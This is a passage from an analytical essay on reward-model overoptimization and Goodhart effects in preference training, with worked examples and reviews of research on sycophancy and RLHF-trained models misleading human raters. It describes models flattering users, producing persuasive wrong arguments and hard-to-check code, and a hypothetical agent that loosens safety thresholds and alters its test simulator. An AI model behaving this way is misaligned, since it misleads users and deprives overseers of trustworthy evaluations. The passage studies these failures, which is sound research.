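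A response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected approval of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and an expected correctness of 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12. The correlations multiply, so the correlation between proxy and correctness is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

| Proxy–approval correlation | Approval–correctness correlation | Proxy–correctness correlation | Expected correctness at a proxy score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
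| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.44 |

A better reward model changes only the first column, so even a perfect one can't raise the final correlation above 0.70. In the last row, better raters with the original reward model give a slightly higher correlation than a perfect reward model with the original raters.

Without the assumption that the proxy is related to correctness only through approval, correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 are compatible with any correlation between proxy and correctness from 0.13 to 0.99. If the 0.8 were 0.6, the correlation between proxy and correctness could even be slightly negative. It can be high because the proxy's differences from approval can cancel out approval's differences from correctness. It can be low because the reward model may track the parts of approval least related to correctness, such as a preference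 for length and polish.

In this Gaussian chain, moral correctness never falls. It rises more slowly than approval, which rises more slowly than proxy reward. Gao and colleagues prove the same for a single link, where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normal. Optimization then selects partly for gold reward and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances, so gold reward always increases with the proxy. Since they observed a fall, something else had to be involved, and they mainly suspect that the reward model fails on responses unlike those it learned from. Likewise, imperfect correlation between approval and correctness predicts disappointing moral gains but no peak, which would require the relation between them to turn downward at high levels of approval.

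Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that both gaps are dangerous. They separate training errors, which come from limited networks, finite data and imperfect optimization, from the error of giving a system the wrong goal, which would remain even if training were perfect. They hold that the same Goodhart reasoning applies to each gap, and that a harmful fall is a plausible default under continued optimization because errors can grow along the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a position paper with no experiments, and "default" is a strong word given their concession that nobody can tell in advance whether a given error will cause a fall.

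If moral correctness rises with approval only up to a point and then falls, a better reward model could make the moral outcome worse. Suppose correctness peaks when average approval is 1.5 standard deviations above its starting level. With a poor reward model, approval might peak at 1.2, and the language model would never reach the point where correctness starts to fall. With a good one, approval might peak at 2, well past that point. Larger reward models delayed the peak in simulated approval in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but that delay isn't evidence of a moral safety margin, because correctness could peak before approval does.

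### Conditions for the curve to carry over

Gold reward has properties that moral correctness may lack. For the curve to apply to moral correctness, it must be possible to rank or score responses by moral correctness, and correctness must not depend on the raters' verdicts. Approval and correctness must also agree over the starting model's responses, and optimization must be able to reach responses on which the two disagree.

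Gold reward is a number by construction, but moral correctness may not be. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows that a harmful fall can be established with only an ordering of states from better to worse, even if some pairs are unranked. It uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which a state of the world is a list of features, a proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Full optimization drives every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible value. Neth adds a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, full optimization must end in a state worse than the starting one.

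Suppose raters respond to an answer's warmth and ignore its candour, and a short answer has limited room for both. Maximizing approval would then replace candour with warmth. If the starting model's advice is somewhat candid, and advice with no candour would be worse however warm it was, the trained model would give worse advice than the starting model.

The result describes only the end point, not how much optimization it takes to get there. A high enough floor can also prevent the fall. In Neth's numerical example, value is the sum of two features, and the proxy measures one of them. Optimization ends with about 4.25 of the measured feature and none of the other. Total value therefore drops from 6 to about 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2.

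Plotting a whole curve requires a stronger measure of moral correctness than judging only the end point. Gao and colleagues average gold reward over prompts, which makes sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful. A researcher who could only rank answers morally could instead plot how often the optimized model's answer is morally better than the starting model's. That plot could still show a peak, but not how much moral value the model had gained or lost. So a researcher could probably order or score answers in plain cases like the flatmate's messages, but it's much less certain that one scale could cover every kind of moral question.

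Correctness has to be independent of the raters, because the rater gap is zero by definition if "correct" just means "what these raters approve of". The curve requires only that correctness doesn't simply follow the verdicts raters happen to give during training, which is a weaker condition than moral truth being independent of human approval in general, a question for metaethics. The Texas experiment suggests that the weaker condition can hold even on a view that ties morality closely to human judgement. If the right verdict is the one people would give after seeing all the relevant comparisons, a rater who sees a single case can still get it wrong.

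Correctness rises at first because approval and correctness agree over the starting responses. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if increasing it also increases true value near the starting point. Gold reward rose at first because even small proxies had learned something about the gold model's preferences. Raters presumably also prefer the morally better answer in many cases, such as when one response helps a user hurt someone and another declines. The agreement is doubtful in personal quarrels, since Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to answers that wrongly took their side. Correctness in these cases might fall from the first step and have no peak.

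An average over both kinds of question can peak even if neither kind does. Suppose the share of correct answers about plain harms goes from 80% to 98% under light optimization and 99% under heavy optimization, while the share about quarrels goes from 50% to 45% and then 30%. With equal weights, the average rises from 65% to 71.5%, then falls to 64.5%. A developer who stopped at the peak would still have made the advice about quarrels worse. This condition seems to be the weakest of the four and probably has to be checked topic by topic.

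Optimization must also be able to reach wrong responses that raters like. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses is a morally bad answer that raters would love, and that the reward model ranks such an answer first. Best-of-4 would find one for 0.04% of prompts, best-of-1,000 for about 10%, and best-of-60,000 for nearly all. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each step makes such answers more common. Ordinary flattery is within reach from the start, since Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that models were highly sycophantic before any preference training. Subtler cases, such as a bad argument that persuades most careful readers, may be within reach only of stronger models.

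### Raters are not a fixed function

A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, at almost no cost. Gao and colleagues could score 60,000 responses to a prompt, and any flaw in the proxy stayed the same throughout. Human raters give far fewer verdicts, and their standards may change as they work. After reading two hundred answers that open by praising the user, a rater might start to find the praise irritating. Her tendency to overrate such answers would then shrink just as the model learned to exploit it, which can't happen with a fixed proxy.

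Raters can also change for the worse. Armstrong and Mindermann describe manipulative advertising that gets people to buy a product, from which a system infers that they really like it. In their formal model, a system that tries to satisfy the preferences of someone who isn't fully rational can score better by taking over her choices than by leaving them alone. If long exposure to agreeable answers made raters expect agreement, new comparisons would favor what the model already did. The measured gap between proxy and approval would then shrink while the rater gap grew.

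Pooling raters' votes helps only where most raters are right, because it reduces the effect of individual slips but amplifies shared biases. Suppose three raters vote independently. If each has a 70% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority chooses it 78% of the time. In the flatmate case, where 27% of raters prefer the candid answer, a majority of three prefers it only 18% of the time.

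Research on mock juries casts doubt on deliberation as a better remedy. Sunstein and colleagues report that discussion tended to raise punitive awards without making them more predictable, and that different juries' awards for the same case sometimes differed by a factor of 100 or more. But this research concerns dollar amounts, the part of the task people find hardest, so it is weak evidence about whether raters would persuade each other not to prefer the backing answer.

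A developer can also replace the raters, give them new instructions or show them several disputes at once. Sunstein and colleagues suggest a similar change in law, giving more control to judges, who see a wider range of cases than juries do. They warn that judges are prone to the same habits of thought and would have to be required to compare cases across categories.

All these changes alter the second link of the chain. Neth considers a similar strategy for proxies in general, which is to optimize for a while, stop when things get worse, and build a better proxy. This requires someone who can tell whether true value is rising or falling. In preference training, the raters are often in the best position to notice a decline, but they won't see it if their approval is what has gone wrong.

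## Which errors in approval would make moral correctness fall

Like errors in reward models, errors in approval make moral correctness fall only if they are concentrated in the responses that raters like best. Whether they are concentrated there depends on the kind of error.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a measure can weaken its connection with the goal behind it. In the mildest, regressional Goodhart, responses with very high approval are partly good and partly lucky, so selecting for approval also selects for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant think this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. A wind gauge may be accurate until the wind exceeds what it was built for. Similarly, raters may judge everyday advice well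 but be fooled by an unusually polished rationalization.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. A teacher who alters her pupils' grades doesn't improve their learning. Careful advisers tend to sound measured and to be right, but training a model to sound measured may teach it the tone without the care. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. The standard story is that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. Preference training has a similar structure, because it rewards a model for gaining approval without specifying how.

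None of the four kinds of error guarantees a fall. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest extremal case, the goal (here, moral correctness) equals the measure (approval) plus a constant that changes at some threshold. If the constant drops by two points, correctness drops by two points and then climbs again.

### Errors that only slow the rise

The gold-reward experiments came with a formula for the regressional case. Suppose that approval A is correctness C plus noise Z, and that C and Z are independent and normally distributed. The average correctness of responses with approval a is then

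E[C | A = a] = E[C] + (a − E[C] − E[Z]) × Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(Z)).

If C and Z both average zero and have equal variances, responses with an approval of 2 have an average correctness of 1. If Z has four times the variance of C, their average correctness is 0.4. The slope of average correctness against approval is always positive, so noise of this kind never causes a fall. A uniform bias changes E[Z] but not the slope.

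Random inattention is one such harmless error. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer the fairer of two answers, but one rating in five is a random click. The fairer answer then wins 74% of comparisons, and its lead in a fitted reward model shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 points. Optimization still favours it, but less strongly. With few comparisons, a bad answer may win by luck, but more data fixes that.

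*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how often an imperfect proxy causes a fall when nobody has designed it to. The experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. The researchers drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the truth and mixed in growing amounts of the other to make worse and worse proxies. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. Human approval isn't a random mixture, so this figure is weak evidence of how likely moral correctness is to peak and fall.

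### A rare answer that raters love

Correctness does peak and then fall in a small invented example. A model has three possible answers to a moral question. Blunt wrong advice has a starting probability of 0.50, with approval 0 and correctness 0. Fair advice starts at 0.49, with approval 1 and correctness 1. Flattering wrong advice starts at 0.01, with approval 2 and correctness 0. Optimization multiplies each starting probability by e^(s × approval) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the ideal solution described earlier, with s = 1/β.

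| Strength s | KL (nats) | Blunt, wrong | Fair, right | Flattering, wrong | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 26% | 70% | 4% | 0.78 |
| 1.96 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 77.6% | 11.2% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 3% | 68% | 28% | 1.25 |
| 3.91 | 1.92 | 1% | 49% | 50% | 1.49 |
| 6 | 3.84 | 0.03% | 11% | 89% | 1.89 |

Approval rises throughout, while correctness peaks at 77.6% and returns to its starting value at twice the strength that produced the peak. The model then gives wrong advice as often as it did before training, but nearly all of that wrong advice is now flattering instead of blunt.

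An answer becomes more common while its approval is above the current average, and less common once it is below. Fair advice has an approval of 1. The average starts at 0.51, so at first fair advice increasingly replaces blunt advice. The turning point comes at strength 1.96, where the average reaches 1, and from then on flattery increasingly replaces fair advice.

Flattery does lasting harm here only if raters prefer it to the fair answer. If the flattering answer's approval were 1 instead of 2, raters would still overrate it by a full point, but correctness would climb toward 98% and never fall. Making the flattering answer a hundred times rarer (with fair advice making up the difference) raises the peak to 97% and delays it to strength 4.26. However, the KL divergence at the peak only rises from 0.46 to 0.67 nats. Making a bad answer rarer therefore protects less than it seems to, at least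 when people measure safety by KL divergence.

Best-of-n produces a curve of the same shape. Fair advice peaks at 93% of answers when n = 6, then falls back to 49% by about n = 71, because best-of-n picks the flattering answer whenever one appears among the n samples.

### When the covariance changes sign

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. Let g be any feature of a response, such as whether it agrees with the user, and let r be its reward. As strength increases, the average of g changes at the rate

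dE[g]/ds = Cov(g, r),

where the covariance is over the responses that the model gives at that strength. It is positive when responses with more of the feature tend to get higher rewards. If g is moral correctness and r is rater approval, correctness rises while the better responses also tend to be the better liked, and it peaks where the covariance reaches zero. In the three-answer example, the covariance is 0.24 at the start, zero at the peak and −0.24 at the break-even point.

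They also give the total change from the starting model:

change in E[g] = Cov(g, e^(s r)) / E[e^(s r)],

with both terms now calculated over the starting model's responses. For a yes-or-no feature, everything depends on whether e^(s r) is higher on average among responses with the feature or among those without it. When s is small, this reduces to comparing average rewards, which is the mean-gap condition. In the example, fair advice has an average approval of 1, and the two kinds of wrong advice together average about 0.04, so light optimization helps. As s grows, e^(s r) gives ever more weight to the highest rewards, and a few well-liked wrong answers can outweigh all the others.

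An example in Shapira and colleagues' appendix has the same structure but a happier ending. Agreeing answers always have a reward of 1, while corrections usually have a reward of 0 and very occasionally a much higher one. Light optimization makes the model agree more, and strong optimization makes it correct the user. Best-of-n has a similar condition, in which e^(s r) gives way to a response's rank raised to the power n − 1. (The rank is the share of the starting model's responses with no higher reward.)

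If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward, because a few overwhelming losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

This can produce a moral peak even without a rare answer that raters find irresistible. Suppose half of a model's answers to a quarrel are candid, a quarter mildly back a user who is in the wrong, and a quarter back the user outrageously, by telling her to take revenge. Mild backing scores half a point higher than candour, so 62% of raters prefer it, while outrageous backing scores three points lower than candour and loses to it 95% of the time. Raters are against backing on average, so light optimization raises the share of candid answers from 50% to a peak of 57% at strength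 0.51. By then most of the outrageous answers have gone, and candour is mainly competing with mild backing, which raters prefer. The candid share falls back to 50% at strength 1.37 and to 14% at strength 5. It seems fairly realistic that raters would reject outrageous backing but slightly prefer mild backing to candour.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. The reward models were trained on human comparisons and had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts were factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, or challenges the language model's earlier answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct any error, and the reward models scored all 128. The agreeing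 responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for smaller and larger reward models.

The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-n to a different language model that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Across all the prompts, the same model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

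This is good evidence that the direction of the tilt matters, and that stronger optimization can improve answers to one question while making answers to another worse. It doesn't demonstrate a peak, which would require the covariance to change sign as optimization gets stronger. The tilt may partly reflect style, since the instructions to support the user probably produced warmer and more confident answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. Nearly all the questions also had factual answers that could be checked. Reward models may tilt more on moral questions, where raters can't look up the answer, or less, if raters dislike answers that excuse bad behaviour.

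### Heavy tails and uneven errors

The regression formula assumes Gaussian noise, which makes extreme errors very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of correctness and a heavy-tailed error is very large, the most likely explanation is one enormous error rather than a very good response with a moderate error in its favor.

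Suppose correctness is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and approval equals correctness except that 1% of responses, right or wrong, get a huge undeserved bonus. If we keep only responses above an approval threshold, their average correctness climbs to about 1.72 at a threshold of 1.7, then drops to 0.39 at a threshold of 3 and 0.01 at a threshold of 4. By then, almost every response that passes does so because of the bonus. Kwa and colleagues prove that average correctness returns to its starting value in the limit whenever the error is independent of correctness and has a sufficiently heavier tail. It doesn't fall below that value, because responses with the bonus are no less correct on average than the others.

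A KL penalty may not prevent this. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a response with a reward above 1,000. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average reward but only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence. With even rarer and higher-scoring responses, the same gain requires even less divergence. The other 999 responses in a thousand stay the same, so average correctness hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of correctness, average correctness instead grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, provided correctness has no upper limit.

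They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of ordinary text written by a language model were approximately normal, though one model's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A search for extremely high-scoring strings also found little. A language model that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have to move about 13 nats from its original distribution to gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These tests concern the reward-model gap. Heavy tails seem even less likely in rater approval itself. If just one comparison in a hundred is decided wrongly by a slip of the hand, no response can lead another by more than about 4.6 points in a direct comparison, though the differences could add up to more over a long chain of comparisons.

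If errors in reward models are light-tailed, independent errors can't explain why gold reward falls. Kwa and colleagues think it falls because the errors depend on true quality, and whatever earns a response an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse. They concede that testing other reward models or searching better might still reveal heavy tails.

Errors that depend on correctness can do damage even if they average zero at every level of correctness. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, correctness is again normal with a standard deviation of one. Errors have a standard deviation of two for responses within one standard deviation of the average, and there are no errors elsewhere. This is like raters who recognize excellent and terrible moral advice perfectly but are erratic about mediocre advice. As the approval threshold rises, average correctness climbs to about 0.74 and then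 falls to about 0.31, because lucky mediocre answers come to outnumber the excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit as zero, but this appears to be a slip. Working through the integral shows correctness slowly rising again toward 1, since the better mediocre answers need less luck to pass. Correctness peaks and then falls whichever limit is right.

### What approval leaves out

A fall in moral correctness is easier to produce when approval ignores something that matters. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which Neth builds on, fully optimizing a proxy with this kind of omission can lead to a bad outcome when resources are limited. With diminishing returns, moral correctness can also rise before it falls.

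Suppose a user asks how she and her brother should divide an inheritance. She gets a share x, her brother gets 1 − x, and the benefit to each is the square root of their share, so extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. Let moral correctness be the total benefit, √x + √(1 − x). The starting model suggests she take only 20%, for a total of 1.34. Raters see only her side and approve of answers that give her more. As optimization raises her share, the total climbs to 1.41 at an equal split, returns to 1.34 when she takes 80%, and falls to 1 when she takes everything.

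Real raters probably give the brother's benefit some weight. If they give it half as much weight as hers, approval is highest at exactly 80%, so full optimization ends at the break-even point. If they give it more weight than that, full optimization ends with a net gain over the starting advice. A model that already suggested an equal split would get worse from the first step. Moral correctness here is the sum of the benefits, but it could be measured in other ways. If it depended on each child's right to half, the numbers would differ, but the peak would be in the same place.

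Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically how such trade-offs arise. It is like walking across a room where going north is real improvement but the proxy rewards going north-east. At first, every step north-east also takes you north. Then you reach a wall that runs east and slightly south. The proxy still rewards moving along the wall, but each step now takes you a little further south. In their simulated worlds, the walls are the limits on how often a policy can visit each state, and the true reward is less likely to fall if the proxy points in nearly the same direction.

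Better writing can make clumsy advice both kinder and more honest. Once the advice is well written, making it kinder may require leaving out something true. This suggests that moral correctness is more likely to peak and then fall in models that already write well, because better writing can no longer improve both kindness and honesty.

The most common omission in moral advice is probably the perspective of people outside the conversation. If a user describes reading a flatmate's messages, for example, the rater knows the flatmate only from the user's account. Developers can tell raters to consider her, which should help, but raters will still know less about her side than about the user's.

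### Moral views at the extremes

Scott Alexander argues in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) that moral views agree on ordinary cases and diverge on extreme ones. Almost every moral view condemns cheating a friend, but a world rebuilt to contain as much pleasure as possible might be close to ideal on one view and horrifying on another. If he is right, raters' approval of ordinary advice would be poor evidence about what they or anyone else should approve of in extreme cases.

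Two moral views can diverge at the extremes without moral correctness falling. Suppose options have normally distributed scores on each view, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. Among 1,000 options, the one that scores highest on the first view will be about 3.24 standard deviations above average on that view and 2.92 on the second. The best option on the second view would score 3.24 there. The shortfall grows with the number of options (among two options it is only about 0.06), but the chosen option is still excellent by the second view's standard. This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant also call "tails come apart". Alexander's extreme cases become dangerous only if the correlation breaks down there, so that the best option on one view is bad on the other.

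Chat advice about inheritances and flatmates seldom gets near such cases, but a system that plans and acts on a large scale might. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will usually cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Its example is a coding agent that manages a power grid. Because the agent's objective penalizes outages, it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. These changes do much more damage than an incompetent agent would have done.

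The central theorem gives a minimum for how much information an objective must contain about what its designer wants:

bits needed ≥ D / p.

Averaged over the environments it might face, a capable agent has some probability of bringing about any given outcome if it tries, and p is the highest of these probabilities. D measures how far the lowest acceptable value is above a baseline, which is roughly the value an agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated objective. If the lowest acceptable value is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. The contractors who ranked responses for Ouyang and colleagues could have supplied about 600,000 bits at most, even if they had ranked nine responses to every prompt. However, the one-in-a-million figure is invented, and a language model also learns a great deal about human values from text before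 any rater is involved.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer the value of one from the value of another. This is a strong assumption about morals, since anyone who knows that it's wrong to read a flatmate's messages can work out that it's wrong to read her diary. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that the agent would often still need an enormous amount of information, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to attain. The result is also hard to apply to preference training because raters mostly judge the text of an answer, not what happens after someone follows it.

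Limited optimization can still be worthwhile. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimization pressure will improve on the starting point, provided that some of the best uninformed policies would actually turn out better than others. Together with the catastrophe result, this suggests a curve that rises and later falls, but it doesn't prove one, because the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proxy that a developer gets from real raters may be a different one, and the theorem doesn't specify how much pressure to apply.

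### Which errors raters are likely to make

Flattery is the error with the most evidence. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement either because they like a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and reward the answer that confirms it. They conjecture that the bias from shared belief is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If they are right, ordinary users clicking on the answer they prefer would produce a more sycophantic reward than paid raters judging strangers' questions. This may matter more for quarrels than for trivia, since users have a stake in the verdict on their own quarrels.

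Whether flattery makes moral correctness peak or decline immediately depends on how bad the model's other answers are at the start. A model that gives many careless or cruel answers will improve at first, because raters are more likely to reject those than flattering ones. A model whose answers are already decent has little room to improve in this way. Its raters mostly choose between candour and polite support for the user, so the covariance between approval and moral correctness may be negative from the start. Supervised fine-tuning has usually removed many of the worst answers before approval training begins, so moral correctness on personal quarrels may fall without rising first.

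If raters share a moral bias, by contrast, moral correctness can fall from the first step of optimization. For example, if nearly all raters wrongly think that adult children owe their parents obedience, optimization will make advice on that subject worse. A peak could then appear only in an average that includes other subjects, as in the earlier example of plain harms and quarrels.

Deliberate persuasion would be the most serious error, because its size depends on the model as well as the raters. A more capable model can make a better case for the same bad advice. In the three-answer example, suppose a more persuasive version of the flattering answer has an approval of 3 instead of 2, with the raters' standards and the correctness of the advice unchanged. Correctness then peaks at strength 1.07 instead of 1.96, reaches only 66%, and falls back to its starting value by strength 1.88. The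 peak measured with a weak model could therefore be at too high a strength to be a safe limit for a stronger one.

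## Experiments that measure approval and factual correctness separately

When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can measure the rater gap directly by comparing raters' verdicts on a model's responses with an answer key. They can then see how approval and correctness change with training. Most of these experiments measure both only before and after training. Two measurements can show that approval and correctness diverge, but they can't show whether correctness peaked, because it could have risen and fallen back between them.

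### Raters who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a question with two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. The answer key came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

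For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This proxy correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

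Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with access to the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged 250 questions without knowing whether a response came from the model before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts. A response counted as approved if the rater was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

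| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong responses approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

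Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

The raters worked as hard as before, but the responses had changed. In the reading task, raters used the full three minutes both times, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed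 every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the answer key and had raters judge responses to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrongly approved responses increased much less than under training for approval. The reading model was now rewarded only for picking the right answer, not for explaining it, so its arguments were generally unconvincing and raters often marked themselves as unsure. The comparison shows that the training method could improve correctness when the reward depended on it, and that a model can become more accurate without winning much more approval.

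In the main result, correctness plateaued while approval rose, but the experiment measured only two points. Shapira and colleagues' covariance rule predicts a plateau when reward is unrelated to correctness. It predicts a fall only when the two are negatively related, and there is little sign of that in this experiment.

### How much of the result came from missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the reading results. They inspected the original code and found that it cut off each passage after about 480 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it judged in 86 to 88% of cases that the shortened version no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so their scores could depend on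 how right an argument sounded but not on whether the passage supported it.

Correctness stayed flat in the Chatbot Arena run. Accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, which explains the flat result.

To fix the Chatbot Arena setting, they then switched to a newer language model that could process whole passages, gave the passages to the reward model too, and had the language model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as proxy reward increased. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from having the passages.

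In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the passage imitates real raters, who can't check long documents in the time they have. The second point has some merit, since people do judge answers they can't verify. But it doesn't explain why the language model should also lack the passage. A model that can't find the right answer can learn little except how to sound convincing.

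Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more persuasive than before in the 28% of answers it gets wrong. The programming result is also less in doubt. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. Overall, the original experiment is decent evidence that optimization can make wrong answers more convincing, but it doesn't reliably show how much this happens in ordinary preference training.

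### What raters and preference models reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 admitted to a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%, often when the first answer had been correct.

To find out whether raters encourage this, they took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted the formula

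P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward broken into 23 parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

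Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of raters' choices, though not always the strongest. Raters were also more likely to choose a truthful response. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

As in the flatmate example, optimization can greatly amplify a small advantage. Under the ideal solution with β = 0.1, a feature that raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56% would go from appearing in half of a model's responses to appearing in 92%, if nothing else differed. In practice other things do differ, and optimization also amplifies the reward for truthfulness. We therefore can't predict from the weights alone whether a model will agree or be truthful when the two conflict.

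Sharma and colleagues tested this conflict with 266 misconceptions. In each prompt, a user states a false belief and asks for a comment. The sycophantic answer was the highest-rated of 4,096 samples from a model instructed to agree convincingly. The preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored it above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually scored below a correction that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

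For each pair, five crowdworkers without internet access compared the sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's belief, which should have made them more impartial than the user, so the rater gap here seems to come largely from not knowing the answer. This test compares preferences at a single point and doesn't measure the effect of training.

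The same paper also tracked sycophancy at several optimization strengths, with mixed results. As n rose to 32 in best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 preference model, responses became less likely to change an answer to fit the user's belief or to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating users' mistakes became more common, as did biased feedback, in which a model praises a text more if the user says they like it.

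The same preference model can therefore make one kind of error rarer under one method and more common under another, although the starting models and prompts also differed. Neither series shows correctness rising to a peak and then falling. Best-of-32 is fairly weak optimization, at most about 2.5 nats, so a change in direction under stronger optimization would lie outside the range that Sharma and colleagues tested.

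A stronger test used the 4,096 samples from the model instructed to agree. More optimization with the Claude 2 preference model made the selected answers less sycophantic on average, but for the hardest misconceptions about 75% of them were still sycophantic. An ideal selector that always preferred the truth reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the samples included a truthful answer, but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

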